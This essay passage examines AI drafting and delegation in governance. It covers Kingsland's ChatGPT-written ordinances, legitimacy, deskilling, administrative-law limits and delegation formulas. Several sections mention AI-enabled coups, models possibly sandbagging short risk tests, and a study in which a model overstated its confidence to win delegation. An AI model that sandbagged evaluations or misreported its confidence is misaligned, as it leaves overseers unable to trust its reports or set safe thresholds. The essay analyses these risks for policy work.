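Other Kingsland laws came about in a similar way. ChatGPT offered in turn to write the full text, a fee schedule and a staff guide for an ordinance to stop contaminated water from flowing back into the public supply, and Spell answered "yes" each time. Two weeks later the city adopted all three almost unchanged. Hampton reports that the water superintendent later told Hsieh that customers should pay the $25 registration fee once, not every year. The AI Governance Institute also mentions an anti-discrimination policy that ChatGPT wrote from one prompt. It passed four days later with only the contact details changed.

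Spell's defence is that people review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text unedited only if it needs no changes. Sessions as short as three minutes don't disprove this, because he could have read the text elsewhere, and 11 weeks passed between the first draft of the data-centre ordinance and the vote. The errors are better evidence against his account. The ordinance named a zone that didn't exist, which anyone comparing it with the city's own list of zones would have noticed. Either nobody made that comparison or the reviewer missed the problem, and without a record of the review an outsider can't tell which.

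Kingsland also shows why a small government would want this help. Spell often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. Without ChatGPT, the city might have had no data-centre rules when the developer arrived. A busy person adapting DeKalb's rules by hand could also have forgotten the hearing.

Spell chose the tool and could have changed anything it wrote, so he was not in a moral crumple zone. The council members were closer to one, because they took formal responsibility for a text whose origin they did not know. In Fulton County, also in Georgia, a commissioner said in September 2026 that AI had drafted some agenda items fully or partly, and two commissioners argued about it before the meeting, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026). Kingsland's council could not debate the use of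 AI because it did not know about it. The city's residents know what happened only because Spell handed over his records. The officials who refused Hsieh's requests avoided the same attention, which gives others a reason to refuse future requests.

### A good rule that nobody chose

Even if Kingsland's ordinance had contained no errors and the city had held its hearing, people might still object to how the ordinance was made. A rule's quality is how well it achieves its aims. The rule is legitimate if people who dislike it still have good reason to accept its authority. A wise decree from someone with no right to issue it lacks legitimacy, while a law that an elected parliament passed properly is legitimate even if it is foolish.

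One argument against letting a model settle the content of a rule on AI is that such rules contain value choices. Suppose a model drafts a law requiring outside testing for any developer that spends more than $200 million a year on training. Lowering the threshold to $50 million would protect the public from more models but burden smaller firms. No calculation can determine how much burden the added protection is worth, so somebody has to choose. People on the losing side can accept the choice more easily if they can ask whoever made it to defend it, and can vote that person out. If the model chose the threshold and no official considered it, the law may still work very well, but a firm that asks for the reason will get a justification invented afterwards.

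*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) proposes a related test for algorithms that influence people. The test is whether the influence comes from an authority those people recognise and whether they have meaningful ways to resist it. The testing law formally passes the first part, since the legislature voted for it. It does worse on the second, because a firm can't easily contest a judgement that nobody admits making.

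Kingsland's ordinance had a provision of this kind. According to Hampton, it let the city manager waive the requirement for closed-loop cooling. There may be good reasons for a waiver, but the council should at least have known that it was giving the city manager the power to excuse a company from saving water.

One objection is that legislators have always relied on unelected drafters, so very little existing law would be legitimate if elected people had to write it. The lawyers in the US House's drafting office prepare tens of thousands of bills, and members vote on many pages they have not read. Spell is an appointed official, according to the Georgia Municipal Association's *Kingsland* page, so the council would have depended on an unelected drafter even if he had written every word.

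This objection refutes the strict version of the argument but not a more modest one. A good human drafter asks what the legislator wants, points out the choices that the instructions left open, and can explain a clause to a committee two years later. A model can do some of this if asked, but it will also produce a complete bill for a legislator who has decided nothing. A law should be judged by whether an accountable person knew about the important choices and could have made them differently, and it can meet that standard whether a person or a model drafted it.

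San Francisco came closer to doing so. Its municipal code and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words. Researchers at Stanford University worked with the city and used an AI tool to find every report that the code required. The city attorney's office then asked departments which reports were obsolete or unnecessary, and the city attorney proposed an ordinance to delete or merge 174 of them. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology* (2025) publicly described this process, including the use of AI. The tool found the reports, but named officials decided which ones the public could do without and can defend those decisions.

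Another objection is that a rule's results matter more than who chose it. If a testing law prevents a catastrophe, the people it saves will not care who set its risk threshold. This is right for many technical details. For example, a model can pick the format of an incident report without any important loss. The objection is weaker for risk thresholds, because people need a standard for judging results, and choosing that standard is itself a value choice. The results may also take years to appear, and in the meantime companies and the public have to decide whether to respect the rule. Legitimacy also affects the results, because a regulator that has lost its authority will find it harder to get companies to cooperate.

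Human decisions can lack legitimacy too. When an AI company sets the risk threshold for its own models, identifiable people make the choice, but the public can't remove them. A threshold that a model suggested and a legislature then debated in detail would be more legitimate.

### How people lose the skill to check

Everything said so far about responsible officials assumes they can still judge the work. People usually acquire that ability by doing the work themselves, and they may lose it if a machine does the work for them, which researchers call deskilling.

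Some of the best evidence on deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom experienced doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced it to 22.4% in the three months after. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

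Aviation has a longer history with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Losing these thinking skills is more worrying for a governance body than losing manual ones, because overseeing a model consists almost entirely of thinking.

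New staff may never develop the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm.

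None of these studies measured regulators, and drafting a law on AI differs from looking for growths on a screen. Losing a skill also matters little when the tool that replaces it is reliable and always available, as calculators are for long division. But an AI model that drafts rules is less reliable than a calculator, and its supplier can change or withdraw it. The officials who check its drafts therefore still need to know how to draft rules themselves, a skill they can easily neglect when the model does the drafting.

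Staff turnover makes the loss harder to reverse. An agency might start with 20 analysts who have all evaluated AI models without AI help. If 15% of them left each year and the agency replaced them with people who had only supervised a model's evaluations, about nine of the original analysts would remain after five years and about four after ten. The agency would lose this experience even if none of the remaining analysts forgot anything.

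| Years after the change | Analysts who have done the work unaided |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 |

If the agency then finds a serious flaw in the model, it can't simply go back to the old method. It has to recruit people from a market where other employers may have made the same change, and have the remaining four train them while the work piles up. The agency will be tempted to keep using a model it no longer trusts. Its managers may also have trouble recognising the flaw at all.

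Bullock and colleagues describe how this could happen gradually. They expect AI agents to pick up an organisation's unwritten knowledge by working alongside its staff, whose jobs would shift towards assigning tasks and checking results. In their view, this would free officials for leadership and ethical judgement. That may be true of the current generation, who learned the work before supervising it, but it is less clear how the next generation would develop that judgement.

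### Staff who can refuse

A large human staff can also restrain its leaders. A ruler who wants something illegal or cruel needs many others to carry it out, and any of them might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this argument about police forces, intelligence services and armies, and warns that automating them would weaken the check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that leaders could replace military and government personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need to win anyone's cooperation.

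The same reasoning applies to an agency that regulates AI, though with less at stake than in a coup. Suppose its head orders inspectors to ignore violations by a favoured developer. If 30 inspectors know about the order and each has an independent 5% chance of publicly refusing or leaking it, the chance that at least one will is about 79%. If AI agents do the inspecting and only three supervisors know, the chance is about 14%. In practice, people influence each other. Fear could silence all 30 inspectors, or one refusal could encourage others, but a smaller staff still offers fewer opportunities for someone to object.

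Bullock and colleagues approach the problem through discretion, the freedom officials have in applying a rule to a case. They distinguish between AI that gathers and simplifies information, AI that supports a human decision and AI that decides by itself. Earlier research reserved the last kind for simple, repetitive decisions, but Bullock and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all decision-making tasks, could also take over decisions that need judgement. They expect power to end up with very few people unless governments deliberately build in ways for others to have input and control.

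AI could also make enforcement much stricter. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Police officers usually let this pass, but software makes every instance visible. Bullock and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement may help by exposing bad laws and pushing legislators to reform them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement could instead crush civil disobedience and obstruct reform, and that the companies behind AI agents could direct the agents to enforce some laws and ignore others.

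This conflicts with the case for delegation. Bullock and colleagues also list fewer principal-agent problems among the benefits of AGI, because an AI system might carry out the legislature's wishes more faithfully than officials do. The simple model of delegation takes the legislature's goal as given, so a smaller gap *b* between that goal and the agency's is always an improvement. But when whoever gives the orders wants something terrible, the public is safer with an agency that has a different goal than with one that obeys perfectly.

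Human staff are not a dependable safeguard. Officials have carried out terrible orders throughout history, and some have obstructed lawful policies that voters supported. Developers already train AI models to decline some requests, and a model that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better check than a frightened employee. *Algorithmic A-Legality* doubts that authoritarian governments could secure AI agents' loyalty, since threats do not work on them. But a government that can have a model retrained doesn't need to threaten it, so this check would depend on who controls the training.

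AI also probably could not replace a bureaucracy as completely as these arguments assume. Much administrative work consists of balancing goals that have no common scale. For example, the Work Projects Administration, a US jobs programme of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Officials at every level resolve such conflicts by bargaining and adjusting to one another, and there is no correct answer for a model to find. Models also tend to handle common cases better than rare ones, whereas an experienced inspector who meets a strange case may realise that the rule needs rethinking. And officials who know that their superiors rely on AI reports can learn to write documents that lead the AI to report on them favourably, much as officials have long manipulated statistics.

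These doubts make total control from the top less likely, but a government may still dismiss its staff because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that AI can replace them. It would then lose many of the people who could refuse an order or report a mistake, and its administration would get worse. In Kingsland, for example, the city's own water superintendent told a reporter that the water fee was wrong.

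## When to delegate: rules borrowed from administrative law

Legislatures have long relied on agencies they cannot fully supervise, and Caputo argues that AI governance can borrow their methods. Administrative law gives an agency room to do its job while others keep some control over it. A governance body that delegates to an AI system also faces the principal-agent problem described earlier, so the same legal tools may help.

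Caputo does not assume that models are trustworthy. He points out that Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do its agencies' work, and would then stop being a representative body. He expects AI governance to need outside expertise in the same way. This last step is the weakest in the argument because similar problems can need different remedies, so it matters why each tool works on an agency.

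### Instructions with limits

When Congress gives an agency power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it. The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let the president adjust tariffs because Congress had said the adjustments were meant to offset differences in production costs between the United States and its competitors. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court confirmed that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. Congress had told the commission to collect "sufficient" money for a fund that subsidises communications services. The Court held, by six votes to three, that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, because the law also said whom the fund should help and with which services.

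Courts almost never find that an instruction fails this test. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Court has used it to strike down a statute only twice, both in 1935. A governance body needs a stricter standard for instructions to a model, because the courts' standard would allow nearly any instruction.

Under the major questions doctrine, a court will not read vague wording in a statute as delegating a decision of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act did not give the EPA power to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court rejected the president's claim that a power to "regulate" importation included a power to impose unlimited tariffs. Six justices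 agreed on that result, but only three relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

Its AI counterpart does not depend on whether courts keep the doctrine. If an official asks an AI system to update a testing policy and doesn't mention internal models, the system should not assume it may exempt them. Caputo suggests that critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI may belong in this reserved class. People would design those rules themselves, or closely instruct and oversee the AI systems that do.

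*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula. A system may act on its own only if the action is likely enough to comply with its instructions, and the required probability rises with the action's severity. A body might require 90% for changing the layout of an incident form and 99.9% for changing which models a rule covers. At the threshold the system must ask, and below it must escalate or abstain. The formula depends on accurate severity scores. A model that mistakes a change of coverage for a change of wording will apply too low a threshold.

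### Who decides what the instruction means

Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves how far an agency's power extends. They still defer to its findings of fact and its policy choices within those limits, and they may still learn from its reading of the law. Caputo interprets the ruling as a judgement that the old rule gave agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight.

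The same division makes sense for a model. Its knowledge of virology is a reason to give weight to its judgments about virology, but not to its interpretation of the scope of its own assignment. Suppose its instructions cover models "available to users", and it decides that a company's own employees are not users. An official should interpret the phrase independently before reading the model's argument, because the argument will probably be fluent and could sway the official's reading.

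The FCC case contains a closer parallel to AI delegation than the relationship between Congress and its agencies. A private company manages the subsidy fund and forecasts its costs, and the FCC uses the forecasts to set the charge. When the rules are unclear, the company must ask the FCC rather than decide for itself. The Court approved the arrangement because the company's figures have no effect until the FCC accepts them, "regardless of how freely given" that acceptance is. In response to complaints of rubber-stamping, the Court said that the FCC's seldom changing the figures could have innocent explanations, such as the narrowness of the company's task.

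That reply is reasonable for cost forecasts but too weak as a rule for AI. Under it, an official who approved every output of a model, including the wrong ones, would count as being in control. Automation bias makes such blanket approval likely, so a governance body has to require more than the Constitution does.

Two older cases that the Court discusses are relevant to capture. In 1936 it struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it upheld a replacement law that let coal companies propose minimum prices but left the decision to an agency. An AI developer whose model sets the rules for its competitors would be in much the same position as the coal producers of 1936. Caputo does not use these cases, but they suggest that an agency should be especially reluctant to let a regulated company's model do more than propose rules.

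### Notice and comment

Caputo also wants the public to take part when AI systems make governance decisions, for two reasons. People affected by a rule often know things that the agency doesn't, and they have more reason to obey the rule if they had a chance to influence it. A model would have to consider the public's comments and answer them in a rational and orderly way.

In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a fish processor challenged a federal rule on how to heat and salt smoked fish to prevent botulism. The appeals court refused to enforce the rule against the processor's smoked whitefish because the agency had not disclosed the scientific data it relied on or answered the objection that its method would make the product impossible to sell. If a model proposes a testing rule, the equivalent is to publish the test results it used and answer any objection that would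 defeat the proposal if true. The duty has force because a court can throw out an agency's rule. It helps only if AI-written comments don't bury the useful ones.

### One threshold, two instructions

Caputo's main example is deciding when a developer should run a comprehensive evaluation of a model's risks. Full evaluations are expensive, so a developer may run cheaper tests first and proceed to the full evaluation only if the model's score is high enough. Caputo thinks an AI system could reasonably research and propose this threshold, given clear guidance and a fixed procedure, while an accountable person might still accept or reject the proposal.

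This seems to conflict with his suggestion that people should design critical risk thresholds. The difference is that a trigger for testing determines when people look more closely, while a critical risk threshold determines how much danger they will tolerate. But if the trigger is set too high, nobody looks, so the choice of trigger can also determine how much danger is tolerated, without anyone noticing.

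Suppose a company has 40 earlier model versions that went through both a short biology test, scored from 0 to 100, and a full evaluation costing $200,000. The full evaluations found that eight versions needed extra safeguards. A manager could give an AI system this vague instruction:

> Recommend the score at which we should run a full biology evaluation. Keep catastrophic risk acceptably low without slowing development unnecessarily.

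The system might survey what other developers do and propose a score of 60 as a sensible balance. It would choose which evidence to consider and give general reasons about weighing safety against speed. The manager would receive one number to approve or reject, so the system would in effect have decided what "acceptably low" means. Because nobody asked, the memo might not mention that a trigger of 60 would have missed two of the eight dangerous versions.

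A bounded instruction leaves it much less room:

> Recommend the score on the short test that must trigger a full biology evaluation. The purpose is to find every version that needs extra safeguards before anyone outside the test team uses it. Use the records of all 40 versions. For each possible score, report how many dangerous versions it would have missed and what the evaluations would have cost. Include models for internal use. Do not change the definition of a dangerous version. Give the strongest objection to your proposal, and ask about anything here that is unclear.

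This time the manager gets a set of options (the figures are invented):

| Score that triggers a full evaluation | Full evaluations | Cost | Dangerous versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | $2.0 million | 2 of 8 |
| 50 | 16 | $3.2 million | 1 of 8 |
| 40 | 24 | $4.8 million | 0 of 8 |

The system has to propose a score of 40 because no other score fulfils the stated purpose. Its reasons cite records, so anyone with access to them can check the counts. The manager can see that catching the eighth version costs an extra $1.6 million, and can defend spending it or explain why not. The objection is also useful, because eight cases are not many. A trigger that misses 31% of dangerous versions in the long run would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all eight. The manager might therefore choose a lower score, or order full evaluations of a few randomly chosen versions below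 it.

Caputo argues that procedure can partly make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise. For example, a reviewer with no training in biology could check that the system used all 40 versions and included internal models. But that check would not reveal whether newer models have learned to hold back on the short test. If they have, the table will look just as orderly and the trigger will fail.

### Red-teaming and computing power

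Caputo's second example is how a company divides its red-teaming effort among possible dangers. An AI system could combine far more data about likely dangers than a manager can, and might give less undue weight to last year's problems. Caputo would require the system to explain its allocations and a person to approve very large shifts. Smaller shifts should also need approval once they add up to a large one. Otherwise, a system allowed to move 100 hours a month without approval could take 50 hours from cybersecurity every month, or 600 a year.

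Caputo's third example is access to computing power. ChatGPT already uses "routers" to decide how much computing power a request gets. If such access becomes essential to ordinary life, he expects that companies or governments may need rules like those agencies follow when distributing essential benefits. Users might then have enforceable rights. Administrative law may fit this case better than it fits thresholds, because a person who loses access knows about it and has a reason to complain, while nobody in particular notices when a threshold for testing is 20 points too high.

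### Where the comparison breaks down

The controls in administrative law work partly because courts and legislators can question officials, superiors can dismiss them, and prosecutors can charge them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) sorts such controls by whether they transfer to software. Separation of duties can become a requirement for independent approval, and supervision can become human authorisation of certain actions. But an AI agent has no career or professional standing to lose, and an organisation can't assume the agent will refrain, as a sensible employee might, from doing something permitted but plainly unwise.

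*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that the law and economics of agency developed around human agents, whom principals control with incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards. Monitoring probably carries over to AI better than the other two. For example, when a court strikes down an agency's rule, officials write the next one more carefully because they don't want to lose years of work again, and a model lacks that incentive.

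Models also differ from agencies in how they spread and change. One model can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it, and a supplier's update can be like replacing an agency's entire staff overnight.

Shajari proposes tying an AI system's permission to act to the conditions under which it was tested. If the model, its tools or its surroundings change in a way that undermines the evidence, the permission shrinks or lapses until new evidence supports it, and it can never exceed a ceiling set by the person in charge. The check happens both when someone approves an action and when the action takes effect. Suppose a model recommends in March that an agency close an investigation, then the supplier updates the model and tests of the new version reveal a bias. If the agency has not closed the investigation by April, it has to reconsider the recommendation. Shajari has tested the design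 only in simulated trading, and it depends on someone noticing the change.

In other respects models are easier to oversee than agencies. People can rerun a model on the same case and partly inspect its internal activity, as described earlier. They can also test it on thousands of old cases before giving it any power, which Congress can't do with a new agency. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests having a model summarise the comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis.

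Ascher compares the model to a junior employee instead of an agency. Managers have always delegated to fallible subordinates and reviewed their work. On this view, an agency should use no more AI output than its staff have time to check, and should not delegate a task at all if checking the result takes as much effort as doing the task. This is stricter than Caputo's approach, in which a good procedure can sometimes replace understanding. The table of triggers passes Ascher's test because a manager could recount the 40 versions in an afternoon, but a model's claim to have found every relevant study on biological risk would fail it.

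### Letting authority follow the evidence

Administrative law mostly sets limits in advance. Several recent proposals would instead adjust a system's authority by formula as evidence about it accumulates.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a mathematical argument for keeping the authority narrow. They prove that it is rational to be willing to delegate every possible decision only if you trust the system's beliefs completely and agree almost perfectly with its values. Delegating one kind of decision can be rational even if the system is considerably misaligned, as long as it is accurate enough or has useful options that people lack. This extends the earlier simple model, in which a legislature should delegate when *b*² is smaller than σ². Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable system will also encounter different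 problems from the ones a person would have faced, so comparing the two on the same test cases may mislead. Their proofs assume that both sides maximise expected utility, which they accept is rarely true.

The most detailed formula comes from Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*. The organisation keeps an independently validated way of making the decision, called the reference, and blends it with the AI's recommendation:

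decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference.

The weight α runs from 0, which ignores the AI, to 1, which follows it completely. The organisation chooses the weight that gives the best total of present and expected future value, where present value is

expected benefit − operational risk − λ × α × BaR − penalty for departing from the reference − cost of intervening.

BaR stands for Belief-at-Risk, and λ expresses how cautious the organisation wants to be. To calculate BaR, the organisation first assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Then

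BaR = *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*.

*H* measures uncertainty, from 0 when the organisation is sure of the state to 1 when every state is equally likely. *D* measures how much its beliefs have just changed, and *C* is the expected loss.

In the biology trigger example, suppose the AI proposes a score of 40, while the company's existing practice is 60. The loss is 0 if the short test still works and 10 if it doesn't, and the company is unsure which is true. For simplicity, the example ignores future periods, operational risk and the cost of intervening. It assumes that full reliance on the AI brings a benefit of 8, λ is 1, and the penalty for departing from the reference is 5α². The present value is then 8α − BaR × α − 5α², which is highest when α = (8 − BaR) / 10.

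| Belief that the short test works | BaR | Weight on the AI | Resulting trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, down from 90% | 1.5 | 0.65 | 47 |
| 50%, down from 80% | 6.1 | 0.19 | 56 |
| 1%, down from 50% | 1.3 | 0.67 | 47 |

In the second row, growing doubt reduces the AI's authority, as Dixon intends. The third row doesn't work as intended, because the company is almost certain that the test has failed, so uncertainty is close to zero and BaR falls even though the expected loss is at its highest. The full rule might still reduce the AI's weight, since the expected benefit would probably fall too. Dixon says that this formula for BaR is not essential, and a governance body would be wise to choose another.

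Dixon treats the reference as a safe fallback, an assumption that suits banks better than AI regulators. In this example the reference is the less cautious option, so the company runs fewer full evaluations just when it begins to doubt its short test. The rule also assumes that a compromise between the two recommendations is acceptable, which is true of a score but not of a choice between covering internal models and leaving them out. It needs reasonable estimates of how each choice affects later conditions, and some of the evidence in the Bayesian update comes from the AI whose authority is in question.

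Dixon tested the rule against five simpler ones in simulated financial markets, with 100 runs for each level of AI quality. It scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the reference did slightly better. The rule had an advantage because Dixon scored all six on a measure of good governance that resembles what it is built to maximise. In a separate set of 500 runs with an AI that failed partway through, following the AI alone lost 2.5% a year, while the governed system gained 5.6%, only 0.3 percentage points more than ignoring the AI altogether.

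### What should count as evidence

Dixon's rule disregards a model's stated confidence unless that confidence changes something else, such as the organisation's beliefs about the world. In an experiment that supports this rule, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026, *The Confidence Game*) told a language model its true chance of success on each task and gave it the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that this eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Even a suspicious user could not have recovered most of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the necessary information. A supplier that charges by use has a similar incentive to encourage delegation, though a regulator's model itself may not.

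A good record can also mislead. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, warns against judging a system by its work after people have corrected it. Suppose a model classifies 300 incident reports and gets 200 right, and staff catch 70 of the 100 errors. The finished work is 90% correct, but if the agency takes that as proof that review is unnecessary and stops it, accuracy drops to 67%. Azevedo would therefore base a system's authority only on its work before correction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also favours giving more freedom to systems with better reputations, but warns that a simple version of this would be open to gaming, for example by a system that builds its reputation on easy cases.

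All of these rules depend on past results, which limits their use for the most important decisions. Suppose an agency starts with no view about a model's accuracy, treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It would need to see 58 correct decisions in a row to be 95% sure that the model is right at least 95% of the time. A model that sorts incident reports could make that many decisions in a morning. A model that sets four risk thresholds a year would take more than 14 years, and the agency would also need a way to tell which thresholds had been correct.

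### What to keep for people

| Proposal | What the AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Caputo | Research and propose testing triggers; allocate red-teaming | Possibly the final decision on triggers; approval of very large shifts; design or close supervision of the gravest rules |
| Ascher | The work of a junior employee | The final word on everything, with extra senior review where AI shapes a rule's substance |
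| *Toward a Science of Intent* | Act alone inside approved limits | Approving the limits; answering questions at the boundary |
| Shajari | Act within authority that grows and shrinks with the evidence | The ceiling on that authority and the policy behind it |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Decide the kinds of question where delegation is expected to help | The choice of which kinds those are |
| Dixon | Supply evidence and recommendations | Governance decisions, including how much caution to apply |
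| Azevedo | Handle work in proportion to its uncorrected record | The quality target; stepping in when the record no longer supports delegation |

In all the proposals, people set the goals and the outer limits, but the proposals differ on individual decisions. Ascher wants a person to check each output, while Shajari and Dixon would let a system's authority vary under rules that people have approved. Only Shajari and Dixon's approach is practical for a billion routine monitoring decisions a month. Ascher's is feasible for risk thresholds, which are few enough for a person to take the time to decide each one.

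## Safeguards to require before relying on an AI system

A governance body that gives an AI system part of its work needs evidence that the system can do that part, and a way to stop using it if it can't. Most safeguards take staff time, and applying all of them to every use of a chatbot would remove much of the benefit of delegating, so the body has to decide which tasks need which safeguards.

### Before use: sorting the tasks

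The body can sort tasks by how much damage an unnoticed error would do and how easily anyone could undo it. A bad summary of research does little harm, and staff can replace it the same day. But nobody can reverse a decision to let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, because other people may already have copied them.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Summarising studies for staff: spot checks are enough | Deleting duplicate records: a person approves each batch |
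| **High stakes** | Choosing which companies to inspect: validation, logging and appeals | Allowing the release of model weights: people decide, and AI supplies only evidence and options |

Since 2019, Canada has had a similar system for automated government decisions, in which duties increase with the assessed risk. Karanicolas (2024) describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal agency that studies how other agencies work.

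Sorting systems by risk takes little effort, but it fails if the people who want a tool can get it into a lower tier by describing it favorably. In August 2026 the US government's personnel agency advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't belong in the category that needs stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Yet a tool that only "supports" an evaluation may still determine whom the agency hires. Karanicolas recommends treating a system's influence on a decision as a matter of degree, rather than asking only whether a person reviews the output. He also warns that systems tend to spread beyond the uses officials first approved, so someone outside the team that wants the tool should repeat the sorting periodically.

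### Before use: validation on past cases

Suppose an agency wants a model to judge whether developers' incident reports contain everything the law requires. The agency collects 300 old reports that experienced staff have already judged and compares the model's verdicts with theirs. If the model's true error rate is *p*, its chance of getting all 300 right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. So if the model makes no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Even a few errors raise that limit considerably.

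| Errors in 300 cases | Error rate in the test | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

When a test produces no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate. An agency that needs to show an error rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

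The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 reports came from 30 companies that each sent ten very similar ones, the model might get all ten from a company right for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same company, the 300 reports would provide only as much information as about 55 independent reports, and the upper bound would rise to about 5%.

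The result also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose all the old reports concern chatbots, but a fifth of next year's reports concern AI agents, and the model gets 30% of the agent reports wrong. Its overall error rate will then be at least 6%, despite its perfect test score.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. If only ten of the 300 reports break the rules, a model that approves everything is right 97% of the time but misses all ten. If the agency mainly wants to know how many rule-breaking reports the model misses, all 300 test cases need to be reports that break the rules.

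Staff can also mislead themselves by trying ten prompts on the same 300 cases and keeping the one with a perfect score. If each prompt has a true error rate of 1% and they err independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get a perfect score by luck. The final test needs cases that nobody used to choose the prompt and that the supplier did not use in training. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommends the check on training data in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), its memorandum on agencies' own use of AI.

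The known answers may be one-sided. Karanicolas gives the example of a system that advises courts on whether to release defendants. If it recommends releasing someone who then reoffends, people learn of the mistake, but if it recommends detaining someone who would not have reoffended, nobody finds out. Similarly, an agency that has inspected only suspicious companies doesn't know how many of the others broke the rules. Inspecting a few companies at random would help it find out.

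If a second expert needs half an hour to confirm each answer, checking 300 cases takes 150 hours. That is reasonable for a tool that will process thousands of reports. The test should also involve the people who will use the tool. Karanicolas reports that the US patent office tried out a system called Sigma but never deployed it, because it made work more efficient only for users with a background in computer science.

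Validation can't do much for risk thresholds because they have no known correct answers. For these thresholds, the agency has to rely on narrow instructions and on people who understand the options.

### Before use: suppliers, evaluators and auditors

To reduce the risk of capture, an agency should avoid using a company's model to draft a rule that will bind that company. This is often impractical, because the companies with the best models are the ones that most need rules. The agency can instead run its own copy of an open-weight model, which may be less capable, or give the same task to models from two competitors and investigate the differences. Neither option helps if all the models are lenient towards AI companies.

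Contracts can give the agency some control over a commercial model. In October 2026 GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, issued a standard clause that lets the government run automated tests on a supplier's language model and suspend its use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But suspension is practical only if the agency has an alternative. The clause makes open-weight models harder to buy than fully open ones, because contractors must apply its foreign-control requirements to models whose developers publish only the weights, but not to models whose developers also publish the code and data.

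An agency that uses a second AI evaluator to check the first should prefer one from a different model family. Because models' errors overlap, it should also measure how much the second evaluator helps. It could plant 100 known faults in a set of transcripts and count how many get past both evaluators. Using two will also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 harmless transcripts, staff may have to read up to 1,000 of them. Where a program can rerun the test and compare the results, it is a better second check than another language model.

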